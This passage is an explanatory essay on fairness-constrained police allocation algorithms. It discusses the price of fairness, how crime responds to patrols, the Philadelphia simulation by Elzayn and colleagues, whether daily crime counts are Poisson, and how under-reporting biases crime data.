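### When crime responds to policing

These guarantees treat each district's crime as fixed, whatever the police do. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that patrols can change crime, but they leave the problem to future work. They mention that Alekh Agarwal and others extended the dark pool method to demand that follows no fixed distribution, but that extension has no fairness requirement.

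If patrols deter crime, a district with many officers will have fewer offenders, the algorithm will move officers elsewhere, and crime may return. This works against a runaway feedback loop, but the correction comes late because Algorithm 2 gives the first day's arrests as much weight as yesterday's. If crime changes after 1,000 days, it takes another 1,000 days before data from the new conditions make up half of the total.

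*Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) simulates the effect of such delays. In the model, police who acted on old data suppressed one burglary hotspot but arrived too late to stop another from forming, so crime rose and fell in cycles. Average crime was still lower than under fixed patrols, at 1.03 against 1.2 in the model's units. An ideal force with complete and instant data reduced it to 0.92.

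When crime responds to policing, equal treatment today can also lead to worse inequality later. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a simulation in which an allocator divides units among locations whose incident rates depend on where it sent units before. The method with the best short-term fairness was among the worst on long-term fairness and on total performance. α-fairness is a short-term standard, because it compares offenders' chances on a single day. In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022) used a similar simulation to train allocation policies by trial and error, and these policies did better than hand-written rules on both fairness and total performance. But the training needs a simulator that captures how incidents respond to attention,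 and a police department would first have to learn that response from data.

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models the response as a choice in which people compare what they would gain from a crime with what they could earn honestly. Jung and Roth also co-wrote the allocation paper. Groups differ in their opportunities to earn honestly. A court sees imperfect evidence about each person and wants to minimise crime. Deterrence depends on the difference between a guilty person's chance of conviction and an innocent person's. If the court convicts 70% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, the difference is 0.6. Convicting innocent people weakens deterrence, because staying honest then offers less protection from conviction.

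The court minimises crime by making the difference between a guilty person's chance of conviction and an innocent person's as large as possible in each group. If evidence is equally reliable for everyone, the best rule for every group is to convict when the evidence is more likely to come from a guilty person than an innocent one. The shares of guilty people acquitted and innocent people convicted are then equal across groups, even though the court aims only to minimise crime. A court that treated a group's high crime rate as evidence against its members would convict more innocent people in that group and deter less crime. The result can fail when evidence is more reliable for one group than another.

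Under this rule, the probability that a guilty verdict is correct still differs between groups because their crime rates differ. Penn and Patty's *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that an institution can equalise this probability too by adjusting penalties until the groups offend at the same rate. However, people from different groups may then receive different penalties for the same verdict.

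Jung and colleagues then add police who choose how often to inspect each group in order to maximise successful inspections. These police focus on the group with more crime until the two crime rates are equal. Error rates remain equal among the people they inspect, but if they inspect the groups at different rates, offenders' overall chances of being caught also differ between groups. An allocation can therefore equalise error rates among the people inspected and still violate α-fairness.

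Whether equal chances of capture reduce crime depends on how deterrence changes as inspections increase. Suppose two groups of equal size have identical incentives, evidence is perfect, and there are enough officers to inspect half of all people. If inspecting a share *r* of a group leaves a share (1 − *r*)² of it offending, each extra inspection deters less than the one before. Inspecting half of each group then leaves 25% of people offending, while inspecting all of one group and none of the other leaves 50%. If the share offending is instead 1 − *r*², each extra inspection deters more than the one before. Inspecting half of each group then leaves 75% offending, while inspecting all of one group and none of the other still leaves 50%.

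Jung and colleagues prove a more general version for groups whose responses have the same shape but start from different levels. Police who seek successful inspections minimise crime when deterrence has diminishing returns, but maximise crime when deterrence has increasing returns. A department can't tell which case applies by looking at arrests under a single allocation. It would have to vary its patrols and measure how crime changes.

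## What fairness costs, and the Philadelphia test

A department that must treat districts equally may make fewer arrests than one that can send its officers anywhere. Elzayn and colleagues measure the loss with the price of fairness:

PoF(α) = candidates found by the best allocation / candidates found by the best α-fair allocation

At a price of 1, fairness costs nothing. At a price of 2, it halves the number of candidates found.

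The price of fairness depends heavily on the discovery model. Districts A and B again have 1,000 residents each, with 40 offenders a day in A and 10 in B. The department has 30 officers and a tolerance of α = 0. If officers are precise, all 30 make an arrest under the fair division, so the price is 1. If stops are random, the department makes the most arrests by sending all the officers to A, averaging 1.2 a day. The fair division puts half the officers in each district and averages 0.75, so the price is 1.6.

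Theorem 4 in the paper gives the worst case for random stops. If *M* is the total population and *m*₁ is the population of the group with the largest share of candidates, the price is at most

*M* / (*m*₁ + α(*M* − *m*₁))

For A and B at α = 0, this limit is 2. The department would reach it if B had no offenders, because half the officers would be searching a district with nobody to find. With 21 districts of equal size, the limit is 21.

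The formula overstates the price of fairness when the force is small and the tolerance α is above zero. At α = 0.01, it gives 1.98 for A and B, but 30 officers could be split 20 and 10 at that tolerance, so the price could not exceed 1.5 whatever the crime rates. At α = 0.03, all 30 could go to A, and the price would be 1.

### How high the price can go with precise officers

A fairness rule can also reduce arrests when officers are precise. In the earlier example of districts X and Y, six officers could make six arrests a day without the rule but only five at α = 0.1, so the price of fairness is 1.2. Donahue and Kleinberg used their per-person measure of a candidate's chances to ask how much higher that price could go.

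If units are indivisible, there is no upper limit on the factor by which fairness can reduce the number of candidates reached. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, one group has 10 candidates every day, another 101 groups have 9 each, and the allocator has 100 units. With 102 groups and 100 units, some groups must get nothing, so no group's chance may exceed 0.1. One unit would give candidates in a group of nine a chance of about 0.11, which is too high. The allocator can therefore place only one unit, in the group of ten, and reaches one candidate instead of 100.

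Splitting individual units between groups avoids this problem. A police department could do it by rotation, so that an officer who spends three days in ten in a district counts as 0.3 of an officer there. The price of fairness is then at most 1/α. This is because the best unconstrained allocation can be made fair by cutting units from each group where candidates' chances exceed α until the chance is exactly α. All chances then lie between 0 and α, and the allocation still reaches at least a fraction α of the candidates it reached before in each group. At α = 0.1, this guarantees only a tenth of the original arrests.

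At α = 0, the price of fairness has no upper limit, even with rotation. Suppose one district has 10 offenders on half of all days and another has 100 on one day in twenty, so both average five a day. If all ten officers work in the first district, they average five arrests a day. Giving offenders in both districts an equal chance of being caught requires ten times as many officers in the second district, where they usually find no one, and average arrests fall to 0.9 a day. The price of fairness is then 5.5, and it rises without limit as crime in the second district becomes rarer and more concentrated.

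For many common patterns of demand, the price of fairness is much lower. If units are divisible, the best allocation generally gives every group the same chance of running short. When the groups' distributions have the same shape and differ only in scale, that allocation also serves the same share of candidates in each group, so the price is exactly 1. Donahue and Kleinberg prove this for exponential distributions and for Weibull distributions with a common shape parameter. For a family of power-law distributions, in which very large demand is more common, they prove an upper limit that depends only on the number of groups. The limit is 3 for two groups and about 77 for 21 groups, but the prices they computed were often around 1.1.

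### When proportional policing is nearly fair

Poisson distributions with different means differ in shape, because larger counts vary less relative to their average. Mettanant and Fakcharoenphol (2021) cover this case in *Fair Resource Allocation for Demands with Sharp Lower Tail Inequalities*. They divide units in proportion to each group's average demand, again allowing fractions, and assume that demand rarely falls far below its average. If units are scarce, nearly every unit then finds a candidate. Twice as many candidates are found in a group with twice the average demand, because it gets twice the units, so candidates in every group have about the same chance of being found. For Poisson, binomial and normal demand with large enough averages, this division is α-fair, reaches at least a fraction 1 − α of the maximum number of candidates, and keeps the price of fairness at or below 1 +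 2α.

Philadelphia's quietest police district averages 7.36 reported crimes a day and its busiest 43.5, out of a citywide total of about 513. If daily counts followed Poisson distributions with these averages and the city divided 250 precise officers in proportion to crime, offenders' chances of being found in the two districts would differ by about 0.01. With 500 officers, nearly one for each crime, the gap would exceed 0.08, because officers in the quiet district would more often run out of offenders to find.

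Ensign and colleagues want police allocated in proportion to crime. Elzayn and colleagues present equal chances of arrest as an alternative goal. The two standards lead to almost the same patrols when officers are precise, outnumbered and facing steady crime rates.

The loss from requiring fairness can also change over time if decisions affect people's later prospects. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari, who also co-wrote the allocation paper, and Wang (2026) study a lender whose borrowers gain credit score when they repay and lose it when they default. Fairness here means the groups' average scores after lending differ by at most α. In a single round, this rule can cost the lender nearly all its profit, even when the groups start with almost identical scores. Over many rounds, the loss can shrink to almost nothing because borrowers who keep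 improving eventually become profitable. The proofs need strong assumptions, such as very rare defaults among the borrowers the lender invests in. The result does not carry over to policing, because the model puts no limit on the number of loans and an arrest does not improve a person's prospects the way repaying a loan does.

### What the Philadelphia test measured

Elzayn and colleagues tested their algorithms on crimes reported to the Philadelphia police between 2006 and 2016. They excluded the airport, the parks and two districts that the city dissolved in 2010, which left 21 districts. They pooled all offences, so a fraud counted as much as an aggravated assault.

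For each district, they calculated how often each daily number of reports occurred and treated these frequencies as the true distribution of crime. On each simulated day, they drew each district's number of crimes from its distribution. The learning algorithm received only the censored arrest counts that precise officers would have produced. The test involves no real arrests, and patrols in it affect neither crime nor what residents report, so it does not show how the algorithm would perform with the feedback in a real department's records.

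The first experiment gave the algorithm the true frequencies and measured the price of fairness. Fairness caused no loss of utility at tolerances of 0.1 or more with 50 officers, or at a tolerance of 0.04 with 400 officers.

The result for 50 officers is weak evidence that fairness sacrifices few arrests. That force has two or three officers per district, and in the precision model nearly all of them make an arrest every day wherever they go. They reach about 10% of the city's crimes, so a tolerance of 0.1 is as large as the average offender's chance of arrest. It would allow a 5% chance in one district and 15% in another. The result for 400 officers is more informative because they can reach most of the crimes, so a gap of 0.04 is small compared with the average chance of arrest.

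At very strict tolerances, a small force may have no useful fair allocation. With 50 officers and α = 0.02, the only fair choice is to send nobody out. One officer in the quietest district gives offenders there at least about a 14% chance of being caught, and 50 officers are too few to bring every other district within 2 percentage points of that. Leaving the quietest district empty does not help, because even in the busiest district a single officer gives offenders a chance above 2%. The paper's appendix describes a way around this, using a linear program that chooses allocations at random and keeps to the size of the force only on average.

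### How well the algorithm learned

In the second experiment, the algorithm started without the frequencies and learned them over 2,000 simulated days. Elzayn and colleagues repeated this for several force sizes and for tolerances between 0 and 0.15. They plotted expected arrests against the actual gap in offenders' chances of being caught, and compared this with the best possible trade-off. The learned allocations made nearly as many arrests as the best ones but were less fair, sometimes exceeding the tolerance. The learned allocations improved as the force grew, because larger deployments produce fewer censored counts.

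In a single run with 500 officers and α = 0.05, the allocation settled well before day 2,000, and arrests reached their final level before fairness did. A department watching only its arrest totals would therefore think the learning was finished while offenders' chances of being caught were still too unequal.

The algorithm's estimates of crime were too low in all 21 districts, but their correlation with the rates fitted to the full data was 0.9975. Dividing a limited number of officers among districts depends mostly on how the districts compare, so underestimating them all by a similar proportion does little harm. The error would matter more to a city that used the estimates to decide how many officers to hire.

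Elzayn and colleagues say the estimates had not yet converged. But more days of data might not have corrected them, because the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. On days when every officer makes an arrest, the algorithm uses the Poisson distribution to estimate how many more crimes occurred, and that distribution underestimates how often very busy days happen. Suppose a district's daily crime counts follow a roughly bell-shaped curve with an average of 25 and three times the Poisson variance. If the department always sends 24 officers, the estimate settles near 23, however long the department collects data.

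### Is daily crime Poisson?

Elzayn and colleagues conclude that Poisson distributions approximate the Philadelphia counts well, though their own tables give reasons to doubt this. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but in these districts the variance is between 1.8 and 4.3 times the mean. The busiest district has a standard deviation of 12.7 crimes, where a Poisson distribution with the same mean would have 6.6.

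The paper bases its conclusion on the largest error in the probability of any single count, which averages 0.032. That is large for a district with 24 crimes a day, where even the most likely count has a Poisson probability of only about 0.08. The paper also adds up the errors over all counts, for an average of 0.2123. Total variation distance, the measure in the learning guarantee, is half that sum, or about 0.11. The standard deviations suggest a distance nearer 0.2, so the published figures may already be halved. Either value is too large for the guarantee to be useful, because by the argument behind Theorem 3, even an error of 0.11 would add 0.44 to the permitted gap in offenders' chances.

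Part of the extra variation probably comes from pooling 11 years of data, since crime varies with the seasons and over the years. Some may come from gaps in the records. Days with no recorded crimes add about 0.009 to the total error in nearly every district, including the busiest, where a day without crime should almost never happen.

In the simulation, allocations based on the poorly fitting Poisson curves gave nearly the same trade-off between arrests and fairness as those based on the true frequencies. This is evidence that the method can work well with the wrong distribution when average counts are large and the force is big enough to observe many of them in full. But each simulated day was drawn from the same pooled frequencies, which removes seasons and trends, so the test does not show whether the algorithm could adapt to them.

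The district averages add up to 513 crimes a day, but the text gives a total of 563.88. The larger figure may include the four districts that Elzayn and colleagues left out. Both totals exceed the size of the largest police force they tested, so censoring occurs either way.

### Crimes missing from the reports

Elzayn and colleagues recognise that treating reports as the truth also affects the fairness results, and they caution that reports may not cover all crime. Suppose two districts each have 40 crimes a day, but residents report 30 in one and 20 in the other. If 25 precise officers are divided fairly according to the reports, 15 go to the first district and 10 to the second, and offenders in both appear to have a 50% chance of arrest. The Philadelphia test would score this division as perfectly fair, even though the chances are 37.5% and 25% when all crime is counted.

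Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated the effect of unequal reporting in Bogotá, Colombia. They generated artificial crimes to match each district's rate of victimisation, then deleted some according to how often victims there report crimes. They gave the remaining records to two forecasting methods, a simple moving average and a model of the kind PredPol uses. Both predicted too few hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever the actual level of crime. As Semsar and colleagues point out, the simulation did not include patrols or what officers find on them, so the distortion arose without a feedback loop.

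Police can also distort the data further when they decide which reports to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%. It also describes findings from Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all. Crimes affecting both groups would be under-represented in the data, but encouraging people to report would help only the second group.

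Small recording errors may matter less. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by Brantingham in which officers downgrade or upgrade offences. Downgrading noticeably changed a forecasting model's parameters only when it was substantial, while upgrading did so at 10%.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) uses crime records to find similar areas, then flags any whose reporting profile differs from those of its peers. A city can use these flags to decide where to investigate, but the method does not estimate how many crimes are missing from the records. If similar areas all under-report in the same way, it may flag none of them.

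At the 2020 Brookings event, Roth said that researchers may talk about trade-offs more than they should. With perfect data and the right objective, a fairness rule does involve a trade-off, but Roth argued that trade-offs "only manifest themselves after you've solved sort of all of the other problems". The example was a health-care product that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, because it had no data on health outcomes. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the product underestimated their needs. Predicting health would have made it fairer and more accurate. Kearns replied that collecting such data costs money. In Philadelphia, collecting the missing data would mean surveying residents in each district about crimes they never reported.
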